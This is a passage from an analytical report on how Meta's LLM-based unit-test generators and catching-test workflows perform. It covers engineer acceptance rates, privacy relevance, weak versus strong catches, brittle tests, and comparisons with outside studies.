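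|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger, first batch | 50 | 47 | 3 | 94% |
| Messenger, second batch | 50 | 43 | 7 | 86% |
| WhatsApp | 91 | 50 | 41 | 55% |
| Total | 191 | 140 | 51 | 73% |

Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 ACH tests they reviewed at these two test-a-thons. In September 2025, Meta wrote that engineers had accepted 73% of "the generated tests", but ACH generated 571 tests, about three times as many as the two teams reviewed. The team picked the WhatsApp tests and the second Messenger batch at random, so engineers would probably have accepted a similar share of the unreviewed tests on those platforms. For Meta's other platforms, the only acceptance results are for 14 tests in the first trial.

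Messenger engineers accepted 90% of their tests and WhatsApp engineers 55%, so the combined acceptance rate doesn't describe either team well. It also depends on how many tests each team reviewed. If the Messenger team had stopped after one batch of 50, the combined rate would have been between 66% and 69%, depending on the batch.

The gap between the teams is too large to be explained by chance in which tests were selected. Foster and colleagues suggest that it reflects team culture, because deciding whether a test belongs in the code base is subjective. The teams also differed in experience, since all of the WhatsApp engineers had worked in both privacy and testing, while the Messenger engineers were testing experts, some with only basic experience of privacy. The tests they reviewed covered different code. The 73% reflects the opinions of 12 engineers, six on each team, so one or two strict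 reviewers could also account for much of the gap. The paper does not break down the results by reviewer.

### Were the tests about privacy?

Foster and colleagues asked the same engineers to score how relevant each test was to privacy. The engineers scored 175 of the 191 tests.

| Relevance to privacy | WhatsApp | Messenger, first batch | Messenger, second batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely related | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 (9%) |
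| Possibly related | 29 | 8 | 11 | 48 (27%) |
| Don't know | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13 (7%) |
| Possibly unrelated | 24 | 4 | 7 | 35 (20%) |
| Definitely unrelated | 23 | 22 | 19 | 64 (37%) |

The reported 36% combines the first two rows, and most of those tests were scored only as possibly related to privacy. Engineers were sure that a test concerned privacy in only 9% of cases. Their comments on possibly related and possibly unrelated tests were often similar, so the two scores are not clearly distinct. Foster and colleagues therefore give an upper limit of about two thirds, counting every test that engineers did not consider definitely unrelated.

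Engineers accepted many tests that they thought had nothing to do with privacy. The paper doesn't report acceptance for each score, but a minimum can be worked out from the totals. The Messenger team judged 52 tests possibly or definitely unrelated and rejected ten tests in total, so it must have accepted at least 42 of the 52. By the same reasoning, the WhatsApp team accepted at least six of its 47 such tests. Harman and colleagues add that reviewers were more likely to accept an irrelevant test if it improved coverage.

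Before the first Messenger batch, the ACH team looked through 60 tests and removed ten that dealt only with null pointer exceptions, errors that occur when a program tries to use a value that isn't there. Two of the ten added coverage, but the team assumed that engineers would reject all ten as irrelevant to privacy. The engineers surprised the team by accepting 47 of the remaining 50 tests, including at least 19 that they scored as definitely unrelated to privacy, so the team dropped the screening for the second batch.

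Dropping it was reasonable, though the evidence was indirect. The engineers had not seen the ten excluded tests, and the paper doesn't report how many null pointer tests were in the second batch or how they fared. The acceptance rate fell from 94% to 86%, but a difference of four tests in batches of 50 could easily be due to chance.

Foster and colleagues conclude that ACH strengthens privacy in about a third of cases and causes no unnecessary friction in the rest. The first claim assumes that engineers accepted nearly all the tests relevant to privacy. They scored 63 tests as possibly or definitely relevant, but the totals show only that they accepted at least 18 of these. If the WhatsApp team rejected its relevant tests, ACH's contribution to privacy would be much smaller than a third. That seems unlikely, but checking would require a table of acceptance by relevance.

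The second part of the conclusion is also too favorable, because engineers spent time on 51 tests they then rejected. They may not have minded, since several asked for more tests. Meta wrote in 2025 that its engineers valued being able to evaluate tests rather than write them.

Meta describes ACH as a way to meet its compliance obligations, so the relevance scores matter more than the acceptance rate. If a privacy team accepts a useful test of an empty list, its test suite improves, but the team is no better protected against the fault it was worried about. The acceptance rate also doesn't show that engineers prefer ACH's tests to TestGen-LLM's. They accepted 73% of the ACH tests they reviewed and 74% of the TestGen-LLM tests on which they made a decision, although the teams and conditions were too different for a precise comparison.

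### The test with a "TODO" for an assertion

Engineers rejected only one test in November 2023, which was for a partly written function. The model wrote a call to the function, followed by a "TODO" comment to add an assertion. Programmers often use such comments to mark unfinished work.

In the web shop, an equivalent test for a half-finished gift-wrapping function would look like this:

```
test_gift_wrap_fee():
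    gift_wrap_fee(80)
    # TODO: add assertion
```

A test that runs new code without checking the result would pass every filter unless the code crashed. The Instagram test got through this way, and the reviewing engineer rejected it because it had no assertion.

The missing assertion at least made the problem easy to see. Suppose the unfinished `gift_wrap_fee` returns 0 for every order, and the model had written `assert gift_wrap_fee(80) == 0`. This test would also have passed every filter, and it would have looked complete, but it would have failed once someone finished the function and it returned a nonzero fee.

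In December, two of the researchers looked at the diffs first, but another test without an assertion still reached an engineer, who rejected it too. Alshahwan and colleagues kept tests with a "TODO" out of the code base but thought some could be useful as hints. The model once generated a series of them for a single class, each running a substantial function that no test had covered before. Adding an assertion to such a test is much less work than writing the whole test.

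### Other reasons for saying no

The remaining reasons for rejecting or withdrawing tests at the December Instagram test-a-thon were that they had little value or were poorly organised. One rejected test checked a *getter*, a method that only returns a stored value, so little can go wrong with it. Two others broke the rule that each test should have a single responsibility. When a test checks several things, its failure doesn't show which of them has broken. The team itself withdrew two more diffs after realising they covered unimportant files.

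Alshahwan and colleagues explain only five of the 69 rejections. The other 64 all came from Facebook, where engineers had the least guidance and rejected the largest share of tests, so the published reasons may not be typical.

For ACH, Foster and colleagues read the engineers' comments on all 191 tests and reported their own impressions, but did not count how often each reason came up. Engineers tended to accept tests that covered lines or branches of non-trivial code, and tests of tricky corner cases, such as special values, even when coverage stayed the same. They tended to reject tests that added no coverage or covered only trivial code, such as a one-line function. They also rejected some tests for style, such as those that used a deprecated API (functions engineers are supposed to stop using).

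Reviewers rejected some ACH tests because they added no coverage, even though each test catches a planted fault that the existing tests miss. The reviewers may have given too much weight to coverage, a familiar number in the diff summaries, or they may have decided that nobody would ever make the planted mistake. The published comments don't distinguish between these explanations, so it is unclear whether the rejected tests were weak or good.

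A simple program could catch several of these problems before review, such as a missing assertion, a test of a getter or a call to a deprecated function. Alshahwan and colleagues planned to add automatic style checks. Such filters would save engineers' time and raise the acceptance rate, but they would not make the remaining tests more likely to check for the right answer.

None of the published reasons for rejecting a test is that it expected the wrong answer, although Harman and colleagues rely on reviewers to catch this problem. There may have been few such tests, because production code is mostly correct. The 64 unexplained rejections could also include some. Or reviewers may have missed them, because a missing assertion is easier to notice than an assertion that shares the code's mistake.

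### What an acceptance measures

Harman and colleagues classify an ACH test as a strong hardening test if an engineer accepts it, which is correct only if the engineer judged the test correctly. An acceptance rate is a poor check on engineers' judgement, because it will also be high if they often approve wrong tests.

To get a sense of how large this effect could be, suppose reviewers at Meta accepted 74% of correct tests and 51% of incorrect ones, the rates at which programmers approved assertions in the experiment by Kaufman and Murali. If *q* is the share of proposed tests that are correct, the acceptance rate would be

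0.74*q* + 0.51(1 − *q*).

| Proposed tests that are correct | Acceptance rate | Accepted tests that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74% | 0% |
| 95% | 73% | 4% |
| 80% | 69% | 15% |
| 50% | 63% | 41% |

Under these assumptions, the acceptance rate would fall by only 11 percentage points if half of the proposed tests were wrong. A rate of 73% is therefore compatible with very different numbers of accepted wrong tests. The calculation doesn't estimate how many Meta's engineers accepted, because they probably judge tests of their own code better than assumed here, and they also reject correct tests that they consider useless.

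Reviewers may also look less closely at a test that has already passed automatic checks. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied six large open-source projects before and after they adopted GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other checks automatically. After adoption, reviewers' attention shifted sharply towards production code. For changes that involved tests, the median number of review comments relative to the amount of code fell to zero. Both before and after adoption, many comments on tests were about superficial improvements, and fewer were about defects. Other changes in these projects may have contributed to the shift, and a reviewer who writes no comment may still have read the test carefully.

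Conditions at Meta made tests easier to review in some ways. A diff from TestGen-LLM or ACH contains only a test, so reviewers have no production code in it to distract them, and the test-a-thons set aside time for testing. The same conditions probably made the engineers more receptive than usual. Foster and colleagues thank the reviewers for giving their time freely, and people who volunteer to review tests may like tests more than their colleagues do. On WhatsApp, the engineers who enjoyed the exercise also reviewed the most tests, so their opinions counted for more. The 51% from Facebook, where engineers had no special preparation, may be closer to what a tool would achieve in daily use.

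It is also unclear how often the same engineers would have accepted a colleague's tests. At the November test-a-thon, engineers added 89 diffs of their own to the code base, but Alshahwan and colleagues don't report how many the engineers submitted. Results from GitHub suggest that the acceptance rate for tests written by people would be well below 100%. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 91.0% of changes written by people and 83.8% of those written with AI agents. Most rejections of the agents' changes had little to do with code quality. For example, another developer had already made the same change, or the change was too large.

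A fairer trial would give reviewers generated and human-written tests for the same code without revealing which were which. It could also include tests the researchers knew were wrong, to measure how often reviewers notice. Neither of the published deployments of TestGen-LLM and ACH included such a trial. In its 2025 post, Meta called for more research on how developers interact with generated tests, though mainly to make the tests easier to use and more widely adopted.

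## How well filtered tests detect mutants and real code changes

Running a test on faulty code shows whether it catches faults more directly than acceptance rates do, since those measure what engineers think of the test. Meta's researchers have tried this with the faults that ACH planted and with real changes that engineers had submitted for review.

### TestGen-LLM's tests against ACH's mutants

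Foster and colleagues compared the two systems on ACH's mutants. TestGen-LLM produced a test for 32% of the classes, but its tests killed about 2.4% of the mutants. ACH produced a test for 5.3% of the classes and killed about 15% of the mutants that the researchers estimated to be non-equivalent.

TestGen-LLM often missed a mutant because it had no test for that class at all. About 70% of the mutants it missed were in such classes. To estimate how well it did elsewhere, take 1,000 mutants. Its tests killed 24 and missed 976. About 683 of the missed mutants were in classes without a TestGen-LLM test, which leaves 293 in classes with one. All 24 kills must also come from classes with a test, so the kill rate there was

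24 / (24 + 293) ≈ 7.6%.

Even for classes where TestGen-LLM had written a test, it killed only about one mutant in 13. If it had written equally effective tests for every class, it would have killed about half as many mutants as ACH.

The rate is low partly because a planted fault may be in a line that existing tests already run without checking the result. TestGen-LLM's coverage filter discards a new test that checks the result but adds no coverage. Almost half of ACH's tests caught a fault without adding any line coverage.

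The comparison favours ACH, though, because ACH wrote its tests for these particular mutants, while TestGen-LLM had no information about the faults. ACH discarded any test that didn't kill its mutant, so the 15% measures how often it wrote one that did. Scoring the tests by added line coverage would have favoured TestGen-LLM for the same reason, with 100% of its tests adding coverage compared with 51% of ACH's.

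A fairer comparison would use faults that neither system's tests were written to catch. Real code changes are closer to this, although most contain no fault.

### The same systems on real changes

Between 14 and 24 November 2025, Becker and colleagues ran TestGen-LLM and ACH on Meta's backend code. They selected changes that a model trained on earlier diffs had flagged as risky. For each change, both systems wrote tests for the *parent revision*, the code just before the change, without any information about the change itself. The team then ran the surviving tests on the changed code. They ran TestGen-LLM with and without its rule that a test must add coverage.

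| System | Tests | Failed on the change | Failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TestGen-LLM, no coverage rule | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 1.6% to 2.4% |
| TestGen-LLM, with coverage rule | 1,440 | 14 | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| ACH | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 0.4% to 1.7% |

The confidence intervals are calculated from the published counts and assume that tests fail independently. The real uncertainty is larger because tests of the same diff often fail together. The 89 failures in the first row came from only 43 diffs.

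ACH's large lead on its own mutants does not reappear here. Its failure rate is slightly lower than that of TestGen-LLM with the coverage rule, but the intervals overlap almost completely. The experiment was also far too small to show whether the two systems' rates differ. If the true rates were 1.0% and 0.8%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 35,000 tests from each system.

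Without the coverage rule, TestGen-LLM's tests failed about twice as often. This may be because the rule steers the tool towards rarely used code, such as early returns, while engineers more often change the main behaviour that existing tests already cover. The higher failure rate is an improvement only if the failures reveal real bugs.

### Why a failure is only a weak catch

Suppose the web shop raises its threshold for free delivery from 50 to 60 dollars. The test `assert fee(55) == 0` passes on the old code and fails on the new code, because the new code correctly charges 5 dollars. If an engineer had meant only to tidy up the function and typed 60 by accident, the test would fail in the same way, but the failure would be caused by a bug.

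Becker and colleagues call a failure on a new change a *weak catch*, and a *strong catch* if the change really is faulty. Their experiments count a failure only if the test passed on the parent revision. With *R* for the parent and *R′* for the change, a weak catch of this kind is

Passes(*t*, *R*) ∧ Fails(*t*, *R′*),

and it is strong if, in addition,

Oracle(*t*, *R′*) = fail.

A computer can check the first condition by running the test twice. The second depends on what the engineer intended, so the oracle problem arises again.

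Becker and colleagues do not report how many of the 109 failures in the table were strong catches, so the failure rates do not show how often a failure revealed a real bug. Dropping the coverage rule may have doubled the number of bugs caught, the number of false alarms or both.

From these results, the researchers estimate that a test written to protect existing code will fail on about 1% of the changes engineers run it on. At that rate, a test run on 100 changes would have a 63% chance of failing at least once. The rate is probably lower in everyday use, because the model had flagged the changes in the experiment as risky.

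### Reversing the filter

Meta's two workflows for finding bugs in new diffs reverse the pass filter. They keep a test if it passes on the parent revision and fails on the diff. Meta calls these tests *just-in-time catching tests*.

Meta looked for such tests among 13,001 that ACH had discarded, an approach it later abandoned. Only 29 (0.2%) passed on the parent revision. This low rate also supports TestGen-LLM's policy of discarding failing tests, because it suggests that most failures are unrelated to the latest change. Most of the other 12,972 tests probably contained a mistake, but some may have correctly detected an old bug (the Regression Only Trap), and some may have called functions that the diff had just added.

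Meta's "dodgy diff" workflow treats the diff itself as a mutant. The other workflow, *intent-aware*, bases its mutants on mistakes an engineer could make in carrying out the change. In its first version, a language model inferred the change's purpose from only the code and the diff's title and summary, without the engineers' discussions or task descriptions.

The intent-aware workflow can still produce false alarms. When the shop raises its free-delivery threshold from 50 to 60 dollars, the model might reasonably list writing `>` instead of `>=` as a possible mistake. The test `assert fee(50) == 0` passes on the old code and kills a mutant with that mistake. It also fails on the new code, even if the engineer has written it correctly, because a 50-dollar order no longer qualifies for free delivery.

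Both workflows were already in production, so the researchers could compare them with the older systems on the same diffs over the same ten days.

| Workflow | Tests | Weak catches | Share of tests | Diffs with a test | Diffs with a weak catch | Share of those diffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TestGen-LLM, no coverage rule | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 1,185 | 43 | 3.6% |
| ACH | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 322 | 5 | 1.6% |
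| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 654 | 26 | 4.0% |
| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 617 | 49 | 7.9% |

Over the longer period from 11 November to 11 December, 3.5% of the dodgy-diff tests and 6.8% of the intent-aware tests failed on the change, so the intent-aware workflow still had an advantage.

The paper's headline result is that workflows with information about the diff produce about four times as many weak catches per test as the older systems. This holds only when the older systems' tests had passed the coverage or mutation filter. Those tests had a rate of 0.9%, compared with 3.8% for the two new workflows together. The new workflows' rate was only about twice that of TestGen-LLM without the coverage rule.

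The shares in the last column are also hard to compare, because each workflow produced tests for a different number of diffs. All four ran on the same changes, so the number of diffs with a weak catch is a better comparison. The intent-aware workflow found a weak catch on 49 diffs, and TestGen-LLM without the coverage rule found one on 43. Knowing the purpose of a change seems to have helped mainly by saving computing time, since the intent-aware workflow produced far fewer tests for about the same number of diffs with a weak catch. It may also have led to better catches, but the paper doesn't break down the confirmed bugs by workflow.

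In April, InfoQ (2026) reported the result as a fourfold improvement in "bug detection", but the figure is for weak catches, most of which are not bugs.

### Sorting bugs from intended changes

To find the few strong catches, Meta uses three automatic assessors to score each weak catch from −1 (very likely a false alarm) to 1 (very likely a bug).

One is RubFake (Rule Based False-positive Killing Environment), a set of rules that searches the code change, the test and the record of the test run for known patterns. A test that failed because the web server was down, for example, almost certainly hasn't found a bug. Other patterns raise the score. If the diff is meant only to reorganise code or remove unused code, any specific change in behaviour is suspicious. It is also suspicious if a value switches from true to false when nobody has edited the expression that defines it.

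The other two assessors use language models, which receive the test, the result of running it, the code change and its inferred purpose. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B answers "yes" or "no" to whether the failure is unexpected, and the score depends on the probability it assigns to that answer. In the second, several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each rate the likelihood of a bug as high (1), medium (0) or low (−1), and the score is the median rating.

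In a trial on 600 weak catches, Becker and colleagues found that when the language models marked a catch as a clear false alarm, they were right over 98% of the time. The researchers warn against reading much into this number because nearly all the catches were false alarms, so a program that rejected every one would also have scored well. They consider the saving in human effort more important. Discarding the lowest-scoring catches cut the number that people had to review by about 70%, so the same reviewers could handle about 3.3 times as many catches, which the researchers round up to four. They believe they lost no real bugs this way, but they did not measure how many were among the discarded catches.

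The researchers also compared the scores with what happened to each diff. They labelled a diff "good" if engineers accepted it and "bad" if they abandoned it, reverted it or sent it back for changes. These labels are rough, since engineers abandon diffs for many reasons and accepted diffs can contain bugs. Still, an assessor that recognises bugs should give higher scores to catches on bad diffs.

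Five of six comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction for the dodgy-diff workflow, but only one of six did for the intent-aware workflow. The three assessors agreed with one another hardly more often than chance. Becker and colleagues suggest that each assessor may be detecting something different, which fits the dodgy-diff results but has much less support from the intent-aware results. The paper's conclusion that there is "strong agreement with human labels" is too strong.

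Weak catches did not predict which diffs engineers would reject. The dodgy-diff workflow had a catch rate of about 11% on both good and bad diffs, and the intent-aware workflow had a higher rate on good diffs (17%) than on bad ones (about 11%). A good diff often changes behaviour on purpose, and a test written for the old behaviour will then fail. This is strong evidence against using the raw failure rate of any generated test to measure the bugs it finds.

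### Eight bugs from 41 messages

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team picked promising weak catches and contacted 41 engineers about them. Eight catches were real bugs. Four would have caused serious failures in production, which the team confirmed by analysing each in depth. Two others led engineers to add code that guards against similar mistakes, and engineers abandoned the diffs containing the last two.

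One passage of the paper gives the number of catches as seven instead of eight and says that 43% were serious, which fits three out of seven. The seven is probably left over from an earlier draft, because the abstract and the reported success rate of 19.5% both match eight out of 41.

With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. The rate also applies only to catches that people selected by hand. The share of real bugs among all weak catches must be much lower, because almost all of the 600 catches in the trial were false alarms.

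Becker and colleagues argue that eight randomly chosen bugs would be extremely unlikely to include four serious ones, because only about 5% to 20% of bugs are serious. The chance of finding at least four among eight is below 0.1% if 5% of bugs are serious, but about 6% if 20% are. Meta had also aimed the tests at risky changes, and reviewers may have preferred to write to engineers about failures that looked important. The result is encouraging evidence for that targeting, but it provides little evidence of how severe the bugs would be if the tests ran on every change.

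The messages described how the code's behaviour had changed and asked whether the engineer had expected it, instead of asking the engineer to judge a test. For the shop, a message might say that delivery on a 55-dollar order used to be free and now costs 5 dollars. An engineer who had meant to raise the threshold could dismiss this immediately, while one who had only been tidying up the code would notice the mistake. Engineers said that dismissing a false alarm took them no more than a few minutes.

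This question is easier than the one reviewers face with TestGen-LLM and ACH, because the engineer has just made the change and only has to remember what it was for. Reviewers of TestGen-LLM and ACH tests must judge an assertion about code that may have been wrong for years. When choosing whom to contact, the team also considered how hard the question would be to answer. A switch from true to false is easy to explain, while a change in the order of items deep inside a large data structure can take far longer to check. The team was therefore willing to accept more false alarms about true-to-false switches.

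The engineers' answers are still an imperfect measure. The 33 cases they did not confirm count as false alarms, but an engineer who misunderstands the requirements can approve a faulty change. The eight confirmed bugs are more certain, because the people who wrote the changes recognised them as mistakes.

In October 2026, Thummala and colleagues wrote that catching tests had moved from a research prototype into Meta's infrastructure, where they help engineers catch more bugs with less work and a smaller chance of false alarms. The production system uses the same two workflows, along with the rules and language-model judges, and people still review some catches. Thummala and colleagues also explain that running a catching test can demonstrate a specific difference in behaviour, whereas a language model reviewing the code gives an opinion about the change.

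### A catalogue of brittle tests

Meta's engineers recorded common reasons for false alarms while examining the 600 weak catches. Many of these involve *brittle* tests, which fail after harmless changes because they depend on how the code works internally. The table lists some of the reasons, with examples from the web shop.

| Pattern | What the test depends on | A harmless change that breaks it |
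|---|---|---|
| Wrong mock | A stand-in that doesn't behave like the real component | The checkout starts to use a feature of the payment service that the mock lacks |
| Reflection | The code's internal structure, such as the name of a hidden field | An engineer renames the field |
| Expected calls | How often the code calls a function, or with what type of input | The checkout looks up an address once instead of twice |
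| Fixed key order | The order of labelled values | A receipt stores the delivery fee before the tax |
| Method visibility | Whether other classes may call a method | An engineer makes a private method available to another class |
| Type mismatch | The exact type of a value | Prices change from whole numbers to decimals |

Meta's engineers rated every pattern in the table as highly likely to indicate a false alarm, except for some suspected mock problems, which they rated as moderately likely. They also found that language models often wrote faulty *data providers*, the code that supplies a test's inputs. A few other patterns, such as a broken test runner, indicate problems with the infrastructure rather than the test.

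This list helps judge TestGen-LLM and ACH because these tests built and passed on the old code before failing on the new code. The tests from the intent-aware workflow had also killed a mutant, so a brittle test can get past the kinds of filters that ACH uses.

The mutation filter may keep a brittle test because of the same feature that makes it brittle. Suppose the shop's checkout looks up whether a customer is a member, and a mutant skips the lookup and charges everyone the full price. One test requires exactly one lookup, and another requires a member to pay 90 dollars for a 100-dollar item. Both tests kill the mutant, so ACH would accept either one. If an engineer later stores the result of the lookup to save time, the price stays the same, but the first test fails because the number of lookups has changed.

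Brittleness does more harm in a test that stays in the code base. A brittle catching test usually produces one message that an engineer can dismiss in a few minutes. A brittle test from TestGen-LLM or ACH can fail repeatedly as the code changes, and each time an engineer has to work out why and repair or delete it.

The catalogue doesn't show how common such tests are among those that TestGen-LLM and ACH submit for review. It lists how likely each pattern is to mean a false alarm, but not how often it occurs. The tests came from backend systems, while the published deployments of the two tools concerned Kotlin code, mostly in Android apps. Different workflows wrote many of the tests, and the engineers looked only at failures, among which brittle tests are bound to be overrepresented.

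Filters could catch some of these problems before a test reaches a reviewer. Meta's rules can find signs of reflection, expected calls, enforced method visibility and type mismatches in either the test code or the record of the failed run. For broken mocks, faulty data providers and fixed key order, the rules use only the record of the failed run, so they can't detect these problems until a later change makes the test fail.

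## What studies outside Meta found

Meta's researchers produced almost all the published results on TestGen-LLM and ACH. The outside evidence is less direct, because it comes from a copy of TestGen-LLM and from tools and experiments that resemble Meta's more loosely.

### Qodo's copy of TestGen-LLM

Meta did not release TestGen-LLM's code, so Qodo, a company that makes AI coding tools, wrote an open-source version in 2024. Qodo first named it Cover-Agent and later Qodo Cover. Qodo's *We created the first open-source implementation of Meta’s TestGen–LLM* describes how the tool, like the original, prompts a model for more tests in the style of an existing test file and keeps those that build, pass and add coverage. The description doesn't mention Meta's step of running each test five times to find flaky ones.

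The main change is that Cover-Agent works in a loop. A developer sets a coverage target and a maximum number of rounds, and the tool adds tests until it reaches either. The developer then reviews the new tests together, whereas Meta's engineers received one test per diff. Developers can also add instructions and extra files to the prompt, including design documents. The model could learn the code's intended behavior from a design document, but the tool still discards any test that fails on the current code.

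Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 often indented Python code incorrectly, which caused trouble because indentation is part of Python's syntax. The tool also couldn't add library imports to an existing test file, which ruled out tests that needed new imports. On complex code, the model kept proposing tests that the tool had already rejected.

Qodo listed the rejected tests in the next prompt so that the model would stop repeating them. This saves attempts, but it also reinforces the pass filter. In the web shop with the mistyped `>`, the correct test `assert fee(50) == 0` fails, and the next prompt lists it as a test to avoid.

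### The filters on faulty programs

Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, tested this copy of Meta's filters on 287 faulty Python programs that students had written for four assignments in an introductory course. Each program passed at least one of the course's tests and failed at least one, and each assignment had a correct reference solution.

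The study compared Cover-Agent with two other tools. CoverUp, a research tool, has similar filters but also shows the model why a test failed and asks it to fix the test. GitHub Copilot writes tests without running or filtering them. All three started with no existing tests, and Cover-Agent and CoverUp used GPT-4o.

The researchers then ran the tests on the faulty program and the correct solution. A test that fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one reveals the bug. A test with the opposite results endorses the bug, because its assertions require the wrong behaviour.

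| Faulty program | Correct solution | Copilot | Cover-Agent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass (reveals the bug) | 194 suites kept | 470 tests discarded | 400 tests discarded |
| Fail | Fail | 66 suites kept | 1,296 tests discarded | 235 tests discarded |
| Pass | Pass | 15 suites kept | 116 suites kept | 29 suites kept |
| Pass | Fail (endorses the bug) | 12 suites kept | 171 suites kept | 62 suites kept |

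Cover-Agent produced a test suite for every program, and 171 of the 287 suites (60%) asserted the buggy behavior as correct. CoverUp produced suites for only 91 programs, and 62 of them (68%) did the same. Discarded tests were counted individually and kept tests as whole suites, so the counts can't be combined into one rate.

The table also shows that the pass filter removes faulty tests. Only 27% of the tests that Cover-Agent discarded had revealed a bug, and the rest failed on the correct solution too. For CoverUp the share was 63%. Both shares would be much lower on ordinary code, which has fewer bugs for tests to reveal.

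Mathews and Nagappan conclude that filtering makes a suite more likely to endorse bugs, since only 4% of Copilot's suites did so. This comparison exaggerates the difference. If one failing test makes a whole suite fail, a Copilot suite with one test that reveals the bug and another that endorses it would fail on both programs and be counted among the 66 that did. At most 78 of Copilot's suites (27%) could therefore contain an endorsing test, which is still less than half the rate for either filtering tool.

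Unlike a pass filter, a repair loop can turn a correct test into one that requires the buggy output. When a correct test fails on faulty code, the easiest repair is to change the expected value to whatever the code returns. TestGen-LLM had no repair loop in 2023, so CoverUp's results are weaker evidence about it than Cover-Agent's.

The experiment shows that the Regression Only Trap often occurs in practice when the code is wrong. But even Cover-Agent's 60% is not an estimate for Meta, because every program in the experiment was faulty, the programs were short student exercises, and nobody reviewed the tests. TestGen-LLM also extended test classes that engineers had written, which can give a model some idea of the intended behaviour.

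The researchers also tried the tools on a few real bugs. In SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, the Morse code for the digit 1 lacked its initial dot for more than three years. Cover-Agent and CoverUp both discarded the tests that encoded a 1. In the web framework Django, a function crashed on dates with time zones. The generated test suites reached high coverage without testing different time zones because the tools stopped once they had met their coverage targets.

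### Whether coverage predicts bug detection

A larger experiment is relevant to whether filtering by coverage makes sense, although it did not filter tests that way itself. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 318 Java methods with known bugs, each in a faulty and a fixed version. Eleven language models wrote about 101,000 tests, with half the suites written from the faulty code and half from the fixed code. A bug counted as found if a test passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one.

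When the models worked from fixed code, those whose tests had higher coverage also found more bugs. The correlation, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for both branch coverage and mutation score, and 0.62 for statement coverage, a measure similar to line coverage. When the models worked from faulty code, coverage was only weakly related to the number of bugs found.

In one example, faulty code misled a model. A Java method was meant to compare the contents of two pieces of text, but it wrongly returned false when they were stored as different types. The model wrote a test that expected "abc" to equal "abc" in the other type when it was given the fixed code, but a test that expected them to differ when it was given the faulty code. The second test would pass a filter like Meta's.

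The strong correlations come from comparing one model with another. Among suites from a single model, the correlation with coverage was weak even on fixed code. TestGen-LLM is closer to the single-model case, because most of its tests came from one model. But Zhao and colleagues measured groups of 100 suites, so they didn't test whether a single test that covers a new line is more useful than one that doesn't.

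A coverage filter can also be limited to new code. *Change And Cover* (2026) describes a tool for open-source projects that looks for passing tests that add coverage of the lines changed in a *pull request*, the usual name outside Meta for a change submitted for review. Such a filter could reject many tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Dipongkor and colleagues of 4,882 pull requests from *coding agents*, language models that can edit files and run programs by themselves. Where agents changed both code and tests, their tests raised coverage of the new lines in only 35.9% of the Java requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. Some of the tests that didn't raise coverage may still be useful, as ACH's were.

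Better models have reduced the advantage of elaborate coverage tools. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* compared CoverUp and three other tools with a plain prompt followed by up to five rounds of repair, on 393 Java classes. The plain method covered 50% of lines and killed 34% of mutants, while CoverUp covered 39% and killed 26%. The plain method also needed slightly fewer requests to the models. About a fifth of the generated tests still didn't compile, so the build filter remained necessary. The models included GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3, which are old by late 2026 standards. The study didn't separate faulty code from correct code, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Mathews and Nagappan.

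### Writing a whole suite from a specification

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source command-line applications and asked for a complete test suite for each. The agents saw neither the program nor any existing tests. This setup only resembles Meta's, because it does not reproduce the filters in TestGen-LLM or ACH.

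For each application, the researchers had a reference program, a reference test suite and about 74 mutants, each of which breaks one requirement in the specification. The table gives the share of each model's tests that passed on the reference program and the share of mutants that those passing tests killed. The last column is from a separate task in which the models wrote the program instead of the tests.

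| Model | Tests that passed | Mutants killed | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

On average, 88% of the tests passed, but even the best model's test suites missed almost half of the mutants. Filtering out failing tests would not have raised the scores, which already exclude them. The models mostly interpreted the specifications correctly, since the programs they wrote passed 82% of the reference tests on average.

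An agent that writes tests from a specification takes the expected results from what the program should do, so a correct test can fail on a faulty program. TestGen-LLM and ACH would automatically discard that test because it fails on the existing code. However, the agent has to choose which of several hundred behaviours to test, whereas TestGen-LLM only has to reach a line that the existing tests miss, and ACH's prompt contains the fault to catch. A tool that extends an existing suite can also copy its style and mocks.

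The agents fell short in choosing what to test. When Egashira and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol run the reference program while writing tests, the share of passing tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants killed barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. In one application, a search command should accept several files, and a mutant ignored all but the first. Sol tested the command with only one file and missed the fault, while Opus tested it with two and caught it.

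Other tests ran the right behaviour but checked too little. One mutant produced a script for the wrong command-line shell. Opus's test requested the script but checked only that it was long and mentioned certain commands, so the wrong script passed.

Suite size explains part of the problem. Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contained. But Opus wrote only 9% fewer than the reference suites and still missed 44.5% of the mutants. Combining suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini helped only a little, raising the share of mutants killed from 54% to 59%.

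Opus also made its own mutants for 33 of the 165 applications, without instruction. This resembles ACH's method and might have contributed to Opus's higher score, but the evidence is weak because Sol made no mutants and still outscored DeepSeek, which made some.

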